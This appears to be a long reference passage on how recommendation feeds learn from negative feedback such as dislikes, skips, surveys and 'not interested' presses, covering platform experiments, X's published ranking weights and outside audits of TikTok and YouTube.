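Behavioural records alone can't always reveal such a mistake, so Facebook also asked people what they thought. *Who Controls Your Facebook Feed*, a copy of the Slate article, describes a panel that began in 2014 with several hundred paid members in Knoxville, Tennessee, and later expanded nationwide. Members wrote a short paragraph about every post in their feeds. Their ratings confirmed that people usually spend longer on posts they find interesting. The ratings also showed that engineers had to compare that time with the same user's time on other posts and allow for slow connections.

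### How rarely people use the controls

Only a few percent of users touch any ranking control apart from following accounts, so most never produce the kind of data that misled Facebook. Use depends heavily on how easy a control is to find and whether it is on by default. One platform in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues summarised increased participation as much as tenfold by methods such as prompting users or putting the control on every item. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, only 0.72% of people hid the number of likes on posts when they had to switch the setting on, but 35% left it on when Meta switched it on for them. Low use of a control is therefore weak evidence that people don't want what it offers, although leaving a default alone is not strong evidence that they do.

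Even people who react rarely do so negatively. A 2022 Facebook analysis, part of a collection of leaked documents, found that people used negative reactions about once for every 200 positive ones.

Avoidance signals can improve a feed even when they are few. Facebook used light forms of negative feedback, such as a click on the "X" in the corner of a post, to train a model that predicted the chance of a dislike. Adding this prediction to the ranking raised the survey measure "worth your time" by 3.3% compared with a control group. The measure of whether posts helped people understand political issues rose by 3.9%, and the measure of whether they led to useful political discussions rose by 4.3%. The prevalence of what Facebook called viral inflammatory content fell by 8% to 10%.

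This is stronger evidence than a fall in dislikes would be, because the survey asked people directly about the posts. But workshop participants considered "worth your time" a low bar that does little to separate good posts from very good ones. Cunningham and colleagues' summary also omits the sample size and margin of error.

When one person's dislikes affect how posts are ranked for everyone, people can use the button to harm accounts they oppose. Some platforms limit how much any one person's reports or blocks can count, or give users trust scores. Facebook found that negative reactions from a diverse range of people helped identify low-quality accounts. Using this information raised measures such as users' judgments of content quality by more than 2%.

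### Live tests of dislikes and skips

At Google, Wang and colleagues tested their "not-to-recommend" training on a short-video service with billions of users. They compared three ways of using dislikes against a model that ignored them.

| How the model used dislikes | Change in dislike rate on the homepage |
|---|---|
| Marked them in the user's history | −0.34% (not significant) |
| Removed disliked videos from the history | −0.84% |
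| Marked them in the history and trained on them | −2.44% |

With the third method, repeated dislikes of the same creator fell by 9.6%. In the researchers' simulation, one dislike had reduced recommendations from the same creator by 64.1%. The figures measure different things, and the simulation tested only the model that picks candidate videos. In the live service, later stages already responded to dislikes in both groups, which left less room for improvement.

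The number of people who dismissed a video also fell by 2.05%, although the new method did not train on dismissals. The researchers point out that the number of viewers fell by only 0.14%, but even that could matter if the people who left were those who press dislike most. If dislikes were as concentrated as Facebook's hides, the 5% of users who dislike most would press the button 17 times as often as the average user. Losing 0.14% of viewers, all from this group, would reduce dislikes by about 2.4% without improving anybody's recommendations. This is an extreme case, and the larger fall in repeated dislikes suggests that the model did respond to users. But the published averages aren't enough to rule out that departures explain part of the result.

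On the service's full-screen video feed, the same method reduced dislikes by 1.1%. Google's estimate of satisfied viewing did not change, but its estimate of unsatisfied viewing fell by 0.35%, so the benefit came from removing some bad recommendations.

In a separate experiment on that feed, Wang and colleagues trained the model on skips. A measure they call overall user enjoyment rose by 0.40%, and the number of people who spent at least an hour a day on the service rose by 0.61%. More watching isn't necessarily good for the viewer. The diversity of recommendations also rose, by 0.88%, which is more reassuring because a model that dropped a whole topic after each skip would probably make feeds narrower. But average diversity can rise even if some people lose a subject they enjoy.

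Researchers working with the Chinese video app Kuaishou found that simply treating skipped videos as negative examples can make a recommendation model less accurate. In *Understanding and Modeling Passive-Negative Feedback for Short-video Sequential Recommendation*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) defined a skip as a view of less than three seconds. In an offline test, they added skipped videos to the randomly chosen ones that a standard model already used as negative examples. This lowered the model's AUC from 0.583 to 0.551 on Kuaishou data and from 0.645 to 0.568 on data from WeChat's video service.

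This may be because people skip videos very similar to ones they like. A video someone watched and one they skipped around the same time were more likely to share a detailed category than a watched video and a random one, partly because the recommender selects videos to match the user's interests. The researchers conclude that a skipped video often matches some of the user's tastes but fails on one aspect, such as its style, creator or music. Their model is designed to identify that aspect by comparing skipped videos with watched ones. Its AUC on the Kuaishou data was 0.636, compared with 0.572 without learning from skips.

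*Learning and Optimization of Implicit Negative Feedback for Industrial Short-video Recommender System* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a seven-day live test of a related system on Kuaishou. The test compared two equal groups of users, using a 5% sample of the platform. The new system learned from a viewing history that combined skips with two levels of longer viewing. It increased viewing time by 0.16%, and the researchers also reported a fall in negative feedback.

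| Negative feedback | Old system | New system | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who pressed "reduce similar videos" | 325,860 | 325,701 | −0.049% |
| Total presses of that button | 1,557,144 | 1,553,241 | −0.251% |
| "Dislike" answers to a satisfaction survey | 3,921 | 3,860 | −1.552% |

These reductions are less convincing as counts than as percentages. Two identical systems could easily differ by 90 survey answers through chance alone, and the observed difference was 61. The number of people pressing the button could also differ by about 800 through chance, and the observed difference was 159. Total presses fell by more, but each person who used the button pressed it almost five times on average, so a change among a few heavy users could have a large effect on the total. The published results include no margins of error.

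The test also can't isolate the effect of skips. The old system lacked the component that processes the mixed history, including the longer views, so some of the improvement may have come from positive signals. "Reduce similar videos" presses fell by 2.18% on a page that shows videos in two columns, but by only 0.09% on the page that plays one video at a time, where people usually skip.

Reducing skips doesn't guarantee that people like what they see. *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026) describes a live test of a model that predicts how long someone will watch a video. Skips fell by 6.2%, dislikes fell by 8.3% and shares rose by 14.6%, but likes rose by only 0.1% and total viewing time was almost unchanged. The rise in shares suggests that people valued some of the videos more. However, a system can also avoid skips by choosing videos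 that hold people's attention for a few seconds longer, whether or not they are glad to have watched.

A fall in dislikes is ambiguous for a similar reason. In the equation Y = Y* × T, dislikes fall if people dislike fewer videos or become less willing to press the button. Random assignment removes differences that existed before the test, but the new feed may change how often people complain. For example, someone who presses dislike several times and sees no improvement may give up. Companies also choose which experiments to publish, and outsiders can't count the unsuccessful ones. Outside audits such as *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), which tested TikTok's response to negative signals, provide a check that doesn't depend on that choice.

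### Surveys in place of missing complaints

Platforms can ask users for feedback instead of waiting for them to find a button. *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes short surveys that TikTok places between videos in its feed. One asks whether the user liked a video they recently watched. Another asks whether a video is suitable for TikTok and, if the answer is no or "only for 18+", what was wrong with it. The possible reasons include sexual content, hatred, spam and lack of interest. A model trained on the answers predicts how each user would respond to other videos, and TikTok adds these predictions, each with its own weight, to the ranking score.

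Some users are much more willing than others to answer surveys. Yu and colleagues therefore trained a second model to predict each user's chance of answering, and weighted each answer by one divided by that chance, as in the earlier example of a listener's songs. An answer from a user with a 2% chance of responding counts five times as much as one from a user with a 10% chance.

The weighting correction fails if, among otherwise similar users, those offended by a video are more likely to answer the survey. Weighting improved predictions for the quarter of users least likely to answer, raising AUC on the satisfaction survey from 0.71 to 0.86, but that test could include only the users in this group who did answer.

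After TikTok launched the system, reports fell by 1.75%, dislikes by 2.57% and survey answers in which users called a video inappropriate by 2.06%. The survey result alone would be weak evidence, because TikTok had trained the model to predict those answers. The falls in reports and dislikes provide some independent support, though they have the same problems as any count of complaints. In a long-term test of an earlier improvement to the model, user retention rose by only 0.01%. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that some people may answer surveys at random.

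Kuaishou gets even fewer survey answers. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the platform shows a satisfaction survey on about 0.5% of video views and that fewer than 2% of users click on it, which yields less than one answer per 10,000 views. The paper's system learns from these answers in a separate set of parameters, so that the far larger volume of clicks and watch times doesn't outweigh them. It then uses what it has learned to adjust the main ranking model.

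In a seven-day test in two parts of the Kuaishou app, with about 5% of traffic, "dissatisfied" survey answers fell by 0.65% and 1.13%, and "satisfied" answers rose by 0.93% and 0.53%. But Kuaishou shows the survey only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the middle of the video. Viewers who swipe away within three seconds almost never see it, so the survey can't measure how many of them disliked the video. Applying the survey results to fast skips requires assuming that people who leave early resemble people who stay.

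Predicted answers are also only a rough guide to individual opinions. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues' workshop that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers, which would account for only about 4% of the variation in those answers. Such a model can improve average results over millions of views but still often be wrong about whether a particular person dislikes a particular video.

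Sparse complaints make experiments difficult to judge as well. *Decomposing Staleness in Recommender Systems* (2026) tested filters that remove outdated items from a feed. Users reported stale items too rarely to produce a significant result in any single test group, so the researchers rated items sampled from the groups each week for four weeks. The ratings confirmed that the filters reduced stale content, and users dismissed 0.16% fewer items, with a margin of error of 0.07 points. This method works because raters can judge whether news is out of date, but they would find it much harder to tell whether a particular user is tired of cooking videos.

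### Asking for reasons and showing the inference

When a user rejects a post, a platform can ask why. Meta tried this in *Shape Your Feed* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026). A language model writes possible reasons for feedback on each post, such as its subtopic or style, and users who give feedback can tap one. The system adds their answer to a written profile of what they want more or less of. A second language model then compares posts with the profile, and the system removes those that conflict with it and reorders the rest.

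Meta tested the system for several months on a random sample of adults in the United States and Canada. The control group saw fixed options such as "spam". Another group received the new buttons without the ranking changes.

| Measure | New buttons only | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on the feedback options | +3.30% | +2.90% |
| Posts dismissed | +0.68% (not significant) | −1.70% |
| Posts disliked | −0.13% (not significant) | −2.74% |

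People chose the tailored reasons about three times as often as the fixed ones. But collecting better reasons did not measurably improve the feed until the system acted on them. The group that got only the new buttons saw no measurable improvement, so the design of the buttons is less likely to have caused the fall in dislikes.

Meta's usual ranking model would not have detected these preferences. Xu and colleagues compared its predictions of "Show less" clicks for posts that matched a user's written profile and posts that conflicted with it. At the 90th percentile, the predicted chance was 20.8% for matching posts and 19.9% for conflicting ones, so the model predicted slightly more "Show less" clicks on posts the user should have wanted. The new system has limited reach in practice because few people give this kind of feedback, and those who don't mostly receive the ordinary ranking.

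Another approach lets people correct the system's conclusions directly. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta system that shows Instagram users some of the interests it has inferred from their activity. Before displaying an interest, the system checks that events in the person's history support it. Even so, 393 users judged about 11.5% of 7,261 displayed interests inaccurate, so activity that fits an interest doesn't prove that the person has it.

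A user who sees "reality TV" on the list can remove it, and the system stores that choice separately from its own inferences. Watching a few more reality TV clips does not put the interest back, because the user's choice takes precedence until they change it.

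## Published ranking code at Twitter and X

Companies that report experiments on dislikes and skips rarely publish the weights they use to rank their feeds. Twitter published its weights in 2023 and did so again in August 2026 under its new name, X. These weights determine how much a predicted mute, block or report counts against a post.

### Four releases

On 31 March 2023, Twitter first released much of the code for its "For You" feed, but not the trained models. It published the weights for actions such as replies and retweets separately. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, explained that engineers adjust these weights too often to keep them in the main code. Messing (2023), in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, put a reply at 27 times the weight of a retweet, while a later list from Social Media Today put it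 at 13.5 times. Twitter probably halved the figure soon after the release, since Narayanan noted that it had already changed the file once.

X published the code for a new system on 20 January 2026. According to PPC Land (2026), that release did not disclose the weights. An update in May added a demonstration model that outsiders could run. Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that X released the working weights only on 13 August, along with much of the code that filters posts.

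Before August, some guides filled the gap with old numbers. In May 2026, Glitchwire reported that the code weighted a reply at roughly 13.5 times a like, but 13.5 was the reply's own weight in 2023. A like then had a weight of 0.5, so even the old ratio was 27.

### The weights

The 2023 and 2026 systems both use the weighted sum of predicted actions described in the first section. The August figures below come from Foreground Digital's *X published the real rules of reach* (2026).

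| Predicted action | Twitter, 2023 | X, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Copying the link | Not listed | 20 |
| "Not interested" | Part of a combined −74 | −43.2 |
| Mute | Part of a combined −74 | −58.8 |
| Block | Part of a combined −74 | −31.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

The 2023 code used a single prediction of "negative feedback" for asking to see a post less often, muting its author and blocking its author. The formula therefore did not distinguish rejecting a post from rejecting a person. The 2026 version predicts each action separately, so a post can have a high chance of being marked "not interested" but a low chance of leading to a block.

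It is hard to say whether X now penalizes unwanted posts more or less than Twitter did. Between 2023 and August 2026, the weight of a report fell from 738 to 468 times that of a like, which suggests a milder penalty, but rose from 27 to 47 times that of a reply, which suggests a harsher one. The models that make the predictions have also changed, so even an identical weight could have a different effect.

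The weights have continued to change. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, tracked the "not interested" weight from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 in early December. The penalty's first two increases were exactly 10% each, so engineers may be adjusting it in fixed steps.

Mick describes the latest change as increasing the penalty for "not interested". However, the weight of a like also rose between August and December, from 0.5 to 0.708, so "not interested" fell from 86 to 79 times the weight of a like. Relative to copying a link, whose weight stayed at 20, it rose by 29%. The order of posts depends on the weights relative to each other, so one number from the file is little evidence of how X treats a complaint.

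### A worked score

With the August weights, a 2% chance of a reply adds 0.02 × 5 = 0.10 to a post's score. A small chance of a negative reaction is enough to cancel that gain.

| Negative reaction | Probability that cancels a 2% chance of a reply |
|---|---|
| Report | 1 in 2,340 |
| Mute | 1 in 588 |
| "Not interested" | 1 in 432 |
| Block | 1 in 312 |

The first section of this reference used invented weights to compare a recipe with a post mocking the user's home town. With the same chances of a like, a reply and a block, X's real weights give these scores:

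Recipe: 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 5 − 0.001 × 31.2 = 0.119

Mocking post: 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.08 × 5 − 0.003 × 31.2 = 0.316

The mocking post still ranks higher, and by a wider margin than before. Its lead comes from the predicted replies, which count the same whether friendly or angry. If the model also predicts a 0.5% chance that the user will press "not interested" on the mocking post, its score falls to 0.100 and the recipe ranks higher. At 0.4%, the score is 0.144 and the mocking post still ranks first. A difference of a tenth of a percentage point in the predicted chance of a rare event can therefore change the order of the two posts.

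Foreground Digital's list has no penalty for a skip, but it adds 0.004 for each second that someone is predicted to spend on a post. A post with a predicted viewing time of two seconds therefore scores 0.072 less than one with twenty, a bigger difference than the recipe gained from its likes. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August code, cautions that such sums ignore how the model scales its predictions.

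Treating a short view as weaker interest is safer than treating it as dislike, because people skip posts for many reasons. But it also rewards posts that people stare at without enjoying. Narayanan had praised the 2023 formula because it appeared not to use the time people spend paused on a post as they scroll. He thought using that time would amplify trashy content.

### Why a larger weight need not mean a worse act

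After the August release, a claim spread that one report cancels 468 likes, a figure that comes from dividing 234 by 0.5. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out that the formula uses the chance that one particular viewer will like or report a post, not the number of likes or reports the post has received.

A comment in X's code also explains that the weights reflect how often people take each action as well as how much X values it, so rare actions such as reports get larger weights. Suppose a viewer has a 2% chance of liking an ordinary post and a 1 in 50,000 chance of reporting it. The chance of a like adds 0.01 to the post's score and the chance of a report subtracts about 0.005, so the report has about half as much influence despite a weight 468 times as large.

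Rarity could also explain why a block has a smaller weight than a mute, although blocking seems the stronger act. If people on X block more often than they mute, predictions of a block need less amplification. Or X may regard a block as a poorer guide to which posts someone wants, since people also block over politics or to protect themselves. X has not published its reason, or the block and mute frequencies that would help to test the first explanation.

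Blocks could still influence the feed more than mutes despite their smaller weight, because an action changes the order of posts only if its predicted probability differs between them. If the predicted chance of a block ranged from 0 to 1% across a user's candidate posts and the chance of a mute from 0 to 0.2%, blocks could change a score by up to 0.31 and mutes by only 0.12.

### Filters and penalties

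The weights apply only to posts that pass X's first filters, which remove everything from accounts the user has muted or blocked. The −58.8 weight therefore affects only posts from accounts the user has not muted.

Until a release in early December 2026, according to Mick, muting an account on X did not stop notifications about its posts if the user still followed it. The user could therefore keep getting alerts about posts that the feed was hiding.

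A penalized post can still be shown, unlike a filtered one. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that if the negative terms outweigh the positive ones, the software moves the post's score into a narrow band just above zero. The post then ranks below every post whose original score was zero or more, but posts moved this way keep their order relative to one another. Few of them are likely to appear, because the system starts with a few thousand posts, selects 50 and shows 35.

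Making all scores positive also prevents a problem later, when X multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75 to lower them. Without this step, the multiplication would raise an unwelcome post's score of −1 to −0.75.

A separate visibility system can hide a post behind a warning or remove it after ranking. It applies 26 fewer checks when the viewer follows the author. Some of the checks it skips use spam detectors tuned to catch as much spam as possible, so they wrongly flag more legitimate posts. These errors may be acceptable for a stranger's post, but for an account the viewer follows, they would override the viewer's choice to follow it. X's documentation for the older system also lists visibility filters separately from the ranking model. A post's absence from someone's feed therefore doesn't show that the model expected them to dislike it.

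### Coordinated negative signals

CVE-2023-29218, a 2023 entry in the public CVE catalogue of software vulnerabilities, described how a group of accounts could exploit Twitter's newly published code. The group could lower a target's reputation score by unfollowing, muting, blocking and reporting it together. The weakness is that the code treats these acts as independent judgements when they may come from a single campaign. A system can similarly overcount two skips that have the same cause.

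In August 2026, Social Media Today reported that the penalties in X's formula apply only to the viewer concerned, and inferred that X had reduced the effect of blocks and reports on what other people see. The formula alone is weak evidence of this change, because the 2023 version also used predictions for each user. Twitter's older code calculated account reputation in a separate component, so a campaign of blocks and reports could harm an account without any fixed deduction in the ranking formula.

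Coordinated reports could still influence the new system indirectly. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* notes that they might affect the model's training, or moderation and safety systems outside the formula. If a model is trained on thousands of coordinated reports, it may predict a higher chance that people outside the campaign will report a post. Raising that chance by 0.05 percentage points would lower a post's score by 0.117, almost the whole score of the recipe. The published code doesn't show how likely this is, because it depends on which reports X uses in training and whether X detects and removes coordinated ones.

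Publishing the weights might help people plan such campaigns. Narayanan acknowledged that risk in 2023 but did not consider it a reason for secrecy, because platforms can detect manipulation and make their systems more resistant to it. He added that this would be harder for Twitter after it had let so many engineers go. Some platforms already limit how much any one person's reports can count, but such limits would help less against a campaign that spreads its reports over many accounts.

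### What code cannot show

The formula uses probabilities predicted by a trained model, and X has not published the live version of that model. A programmer told Robison (2023) that the "actual magic" was in the missing models. Narayanan thought Twitter couldn't release them without violating users' privacy, because they were trained on what people did on the service. According to the documentation for the January 2026 release, quoted by PPC Land, the published model is "representative" of the internal one, apart from some changes for scale. Outsiders can therefore calculate how a 0.5% chance of "not interested" affects a score, but they can't tell whether the live model would predict 0.5% for a given person and post.

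Published code may also differ from the settings in use. By December, X had created labels for posts that fish for replies, and according to its description of one label, the ranking ignores predicted replies to such posts. Mick found most of the necessary parts switched on, but the final switch was not in the public code, so he could not confirm that the rule was active.

Another rule was in the code but switched off. It would cut the scores of some strangers' posts by 70% if they received more than seven reposts per hundred likes, or far more link clicks than usual. X calls this pattern "negativity". The rule would infer negativity without any complaints, and it could be wrong. A flood warning, for example, might get many reposts and few likes because people want to pass it on but don't want to "like" bad news.

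Elon Musk, X's owner, promised in July 2026 to invite outside reviewers to check that the live system matches the public code, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Such a review could show whether a particular switch is on, but not how the system changes people's feeds, because feeds also depend on users' responses and how the model learns from them.

Narayanan gave an example from 2023, when Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. A post with a higher score reaches more people, whose reactions then affect where the system shows it next, so the final increase in audience could be smaller or larger than the multiplier. Likewise, doubling the penalty for "not interested" would not necessarily halve the number of unwanted posts, and only an experiment on the live service could measure the effect.

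## Outside audits of skip and "not interested" signals

Outsiders can run experiments on a live service too. Some researchers use sock-puppet accounts, which follow a script, and others recruit volunteers who let them record what a platform recommends. Either way, they see only the recommendations and have to guess the rules behind them.

### Cloned accounts on TikTok

For *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, a team at Northeastern University tested whether TikTok users can get rid of a topic after showing interest in it. To compare a skip with a press of "not interested", the team cloned accounts so that their histories would be identical. They ran the app on simulated Android phones and recorded the messages it sent to TikTok about each video. They sent the same messages on behalf of new accounts, and TikTok treated those accounts as if they had watched the videos. In a check, four clones were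 shown about as much cooking content as the original account, and far more than three new accounts with no copied history.

The main experiment covered cooking, fitness and sports betting, in three phases of 200 videos each. In the first phase, an account searched for its topic and watched 25 of the results. It then went through its feed, watching every video on the topic and skipping the rest within two seconds. The chosen topic made up 44.5% of the feed for cooking and betting accounts, and 38% for fitness accounts. In the feeds of accounts that skipped everything, cooking made up 8.5% and the other two topics 1.5% each.

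In the second phase, some clones skipped every video. Others watched each video on the topic and then pressed "not interested", which TikTok puts in the share menu or shows after a long press. A preliminary test on cooking also included clones that kept watching, and used two accounts for each behaviour.

| Behaviour | Cooking videos out of 400 | Share of feed |
|---|---|---|
| Kept watching cooking videos | 122 | 30.5% |
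| Skipped everything | 64 | 16% |
| Watched, then pressed "not interested" | 19 | 4.75% |

The lowest figure did not differ significantly from the share in a feed with no history of interest in cooking. The accounts pressed the button once for each cooking video they detected, so each needed only nine or ten presses to reach that level. Those presses also outweighed the views just before them.

The result for skipping is harder to interpret because these accounts skipped cooking videos no more often than other videos, so their skips didn't indicate a particular dislike of cooking. The share of cooking videos may have fallen because the accounts had stopped watching them, not because TikTok treated skips as rejections. A real user who skips cooking but watches cycling would give the system clearer evidence of a dislike.

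The researchers then ran the experiment five times for each topic. In three runs for cooking, three for fitness and four for betting, accounts that pressed the button saw significantly fewer videos on the topic than accounts that skipped. In the other five runs, skipping worked about as well.

ChatGPT classified each video as on or off topic using its description, hashtags and similar text. It missed about a fifth of the videos that a majority of four human raters labelled as cooking, so the true shares of cooking were probably higher. The comparisons between accounts are more reliable because the same classifier labelled every account's videos.

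### Going back to a rejected topic

In the third phase, half of the accounts kept skipping videos or pressing "not interested", and the other half went back to watching every video on their topic. The researchers called it a relapse if an account that resumed watching saw significantly more videos on its topic than its counterpart.

| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "not interested" |
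|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |

Every account that relapsed had started watching the topic again. No account stopped pressing the button and then ignored the topic, so the audit can't show whether the effect of a press wears off by itself. It does show that later behaviour can override an earlier instruction. The paper's abstract refers to accounts that "cease to indicate disinterest", which could wrongly suggest that the topic returned merely because they stopped pressing the button.

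Relapses were less common after "not interested" (5 of 15 runs) than after skipping (11 of 15). If relapse were equally likely after either signal, a gap this wide would still occur in about one such experiment in 15. The button may also have prevented relapses by leaving fewer videos to go back to, which is partly why the researchers kept the phases short. A shortage of videos could also explain why betting had fewer relapses, since an ordinary feed had about three betting videos in 200, compared with 17 cooking videos.

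The topic may have partly returned even in a run that recorded no relapse. If the account that kept pressing "not interested" saw 10 topic videos out of 200, the account that stopped would have had to see at least 25 for the difference to count as a relapse.

There is a good case for letting later behaviour override a "not interested" press, because people change their minds. Someone who rejected cooking videos during an illness may enjoy them again a month later. If the feed still followed the old instruction, they would have to remember giving it and work out how to undo it. They may also have meant to reject only a few videos.

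However, people also press the button to curb a habit. Someone trying to stop gambling may reject betting clips because they know they will watch them if they appear. Watching one is then the lapse they were trying to prevent, and a feed that responds with more betting clips makes another lapse more likely.

A system that has only the viewing record cannot easily tell these people apart. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of the people who rejected betting videos have since changed their minds. They watch 60% of the betting clips they see, while those who still want to avoid betting watch 20%. One watched clip raises the probability that a person has changed their mind from 30% to 56%. Three in a row raise it to 92%, if each is an independent choice. But if the people who still want to avoid betting have a gambling habit and also watch 60% of the clips, the probability stays at 30%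 however many they watch. The viewing record is therefore least informative about people with a gambling habit, who most need the instruction to last.

The two possible mistakes also have different consequences. A user who misses cooking videos can search for them, but one who sees betting clips again may lose money. This is a reason to let cooking videos return automatically but to ask the user before bringing back betting clips. The topic is only a rough guide, though, because cooking videos can harm someone with an eating disorder.

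The researchers warn that real users may have different experiences. The researchers' accounts never liked, shared or commented on anything, and they didn't take up a new interest while rejecting the old one. Real users might do these things, which could push the unwanted topic out faster. They might also be less persistent than a script.

### Two YouTube studies

Two studies of YouTube, both with data from 2022, reached nearly opposite conclusions about "not interested". Ricks and McCrosky (2022) ran one of them, *Does This Button Work?*, for Mozilla. Their volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to every video and randomly assigned each volunteer to a group. Depending on the group, the button sent YouTube a dislike, a "not interested", a "don't recommend channel", a request to remove the video from the watch history or, in the control group, nothing.

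Mozilla's *Quantitative study* covered 22,722 people between December 2021 and June 2022. Of these, 6,147 rejected at least one video. The researchers paired each rejected video with the videos YouTube later recommended to the same person, and counted a recommendation as bad if the two were too similar. Research assistants judged 44,434 pairs, and a model trained on their judgments estimated the rest.

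Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, used 140 sock-puppet accounts, one of which failed. Each account watched 40 videos on one of four topics: the alt-right, criticism of religion, the American political left or the American political right. It then tried 40 times to remove the topic from its recommendations, using the same method each time. Before and after each stage, the researchers recorded the top ten recommendations on YouTube's homepage and beside a video on the topic.

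The table compares the fall in topic videos on the homepage in Liu and colleagues' study with the share of bad recommendations that each control prevented in the volunteer study. The volunteer study's figures come from Mozilla's summary of it, *Does this button work?*

| Control | Bad recommendations prevented (volunteers) | Fall in topic videos on the homepage (scripts) |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% | 49% |
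| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| Dislike | 12% | 45% for videos already watched, 30% for new recommendations |
| "Not interested" | 11% | 88% |

The volunteer column compares each group with the control group, while the script column compares the same accounts before and after they used the controls. In accounts that only refreshed the homepage, the share of topic videos rose by an average of 32%, although the rise was not statistically significant. The script column may therefore understate what the controls achieved.

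Mozilla's percentages come from pairs that the research assistants judged, and the researchers had used their model to help select many of those pairs. Bad recommendations were much rarer overall, at about 2.3% of the control group's recommendations, according to *Meager and inadequate*, Mozilla's chapter on the results. If "don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of those, the rate would fall to about 1.3%.

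Even "don't recommend channel", the clearest instruction, did not always work. After volunteers used it, about 0.1% of later recommendations came from the same channel as the rejected video, compared with about 0.4% in the control group. A strict filter would have reduced this to zero. Some volunteers may have given YouTube a reason to recommend the channel again, for example by finding one of its videos through a search, but Mozilla doubts that this explains every case.

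Volunteers also complained that rejected topics returned. "Eventually it always comes back," one told Mozilla. In the experiment, however, the controls were about as effective more than four weeks after a rejection as they were in the first week, and bad recommendations became rarer over time. This suggests that the controls had a small effect from the start, rather than one that gradually faded.

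### Why the YouTube results differ

The scripts gave YouTube much more consistent evidence than the volunteers did. Each script could press "not interested" up to 40 times, always on channels from the same topic, during an audit of less than six hours. The volunteers who rejected anything did so about five times on average, over up to seven months and on whatever videos annoyed them. A recommender can detect what 40 rejected videos have in common but may learn little from five unrelated ones.

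This would explain why the studies disagree most about "not interested" and least about "don't recommend channel". One press identifies the unwanted channel, so repetition adds little. Removing videos from the watch history probably worked better for the scripts because forty deletions could remove nearly everything they had watched, whereas a volunteer might have years of other videos.

Volunteers' later behaviour may also have weakened the effect. Liu and colleagues point out that volunteers could have kept watching videos like the ones they rejected, which the researchers' scripts never did. Volunteers could also use YouTube's own buttons, even in the control group, which would make the extension's signals look less effective. Mozilla acknowledges that people's viewing after a rejection might justify some of the similar recommendations. The relapses on TikTok make this more plausible,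 but neither YouTube study tested it.

The studies also defined similarity differently. Liu and colleagues labelled whole channels, so a music video from an alt-right channel would count as alt-right. Mozilla's assistants compared individual videos. One volunteer rejected a Fox News clip in which the presenter Tucker Carlson criticised Justin Trudeau, and YouTube later recommended a clip of Carlson talking about transgender people. Mozilla gives this as an example of a bad recommendation. It was bad if the volunteer objected to Carlson, but perhaps not if they were tired of Canadian politics. This uncertainty did not arise with the scripts, because their instructions specified what to reject.

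According to a repost of a news article, *The 'You' in YouTube matters very little*, YouTube objected that Mozilla's method ignored how its controls work. The objection has some merit if YouTube intends "not interested" to affect little beyond that one video. Mozilla concedes that pressing the button once perhaps shouldn't suppress a whole topic, but argues that users have no other tools for preventing unwanted recommendations and should be able to rely on the existing ones.

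How well these methods work also depends on the page. None of the scripts' methods significantly reduced videos on the unwanted topic in the list beside a playing video, and Mozilla also found that the controls worked less well there than on the homepage. Liu and colleagues always collected this list beside the same video on that topic, and they suspect that the playing video influences the list more than past feedback does. A change of playing video could also explain an earlier audit's finding that watching videos debunking a conspiracy theory improved the list, because that audit measured the list first beside a video promoting the theory and then beside one debunking it.

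Liu and colleagues' result for that list is also weak evidence that the controls do nothing there, because they had only five accounts for each combination of topic and method. With so few accounts, their test detects an effect only if nearly all five change in the same direction.

They also surveyed 300 American adults who used YouTube. After adjusting for age and gender, they estimated that 44% of such users didn't know the "not interested" button existed. People who had used the controls against unwanted recommendations rated "don't recommend channel" highest, at 4.1 out of 5, followed by deleting videos from the history (3.8), "not interested" (3.4) and dislike (2.5). The top two are in the same order as in Mozilla's experiment. These ratings may partly reflect how easily people notice whether a channel has gone.

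Together, the two studies suggest that on YouTube in 2022, pressing "not interested" persistently could clear a topic from the homepage, but pressing it occasionally did little. Users had no way to tell YouTube that they wanted a whole topic removed.

### Written instructions

Meta has begun to let users of Threads, its text-based network, put such instructions into words. They can write a public post addressed to "Dear Algo" that asks for more or less of something, and the request lasts three days. One of Meta's examples, according to PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*, is a request for fewer posts about a television show that the user hasn't watched yet.

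Instagram took a different approach with "Your Algorithm", a list of inferred interests that users can edit. *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* (Bell, 2026) reports that the feature began with Reels and reached the main feed in June 2026. In October, Facebook added a chatbot prompt to its own version so that users could describe what they wanted in plain language. *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) also describes follow-up questions that Facebook may ask after someone presses "Interested" or "Not interested". A person who rejects the barbecued rabbits could now explain that they still like food videos.

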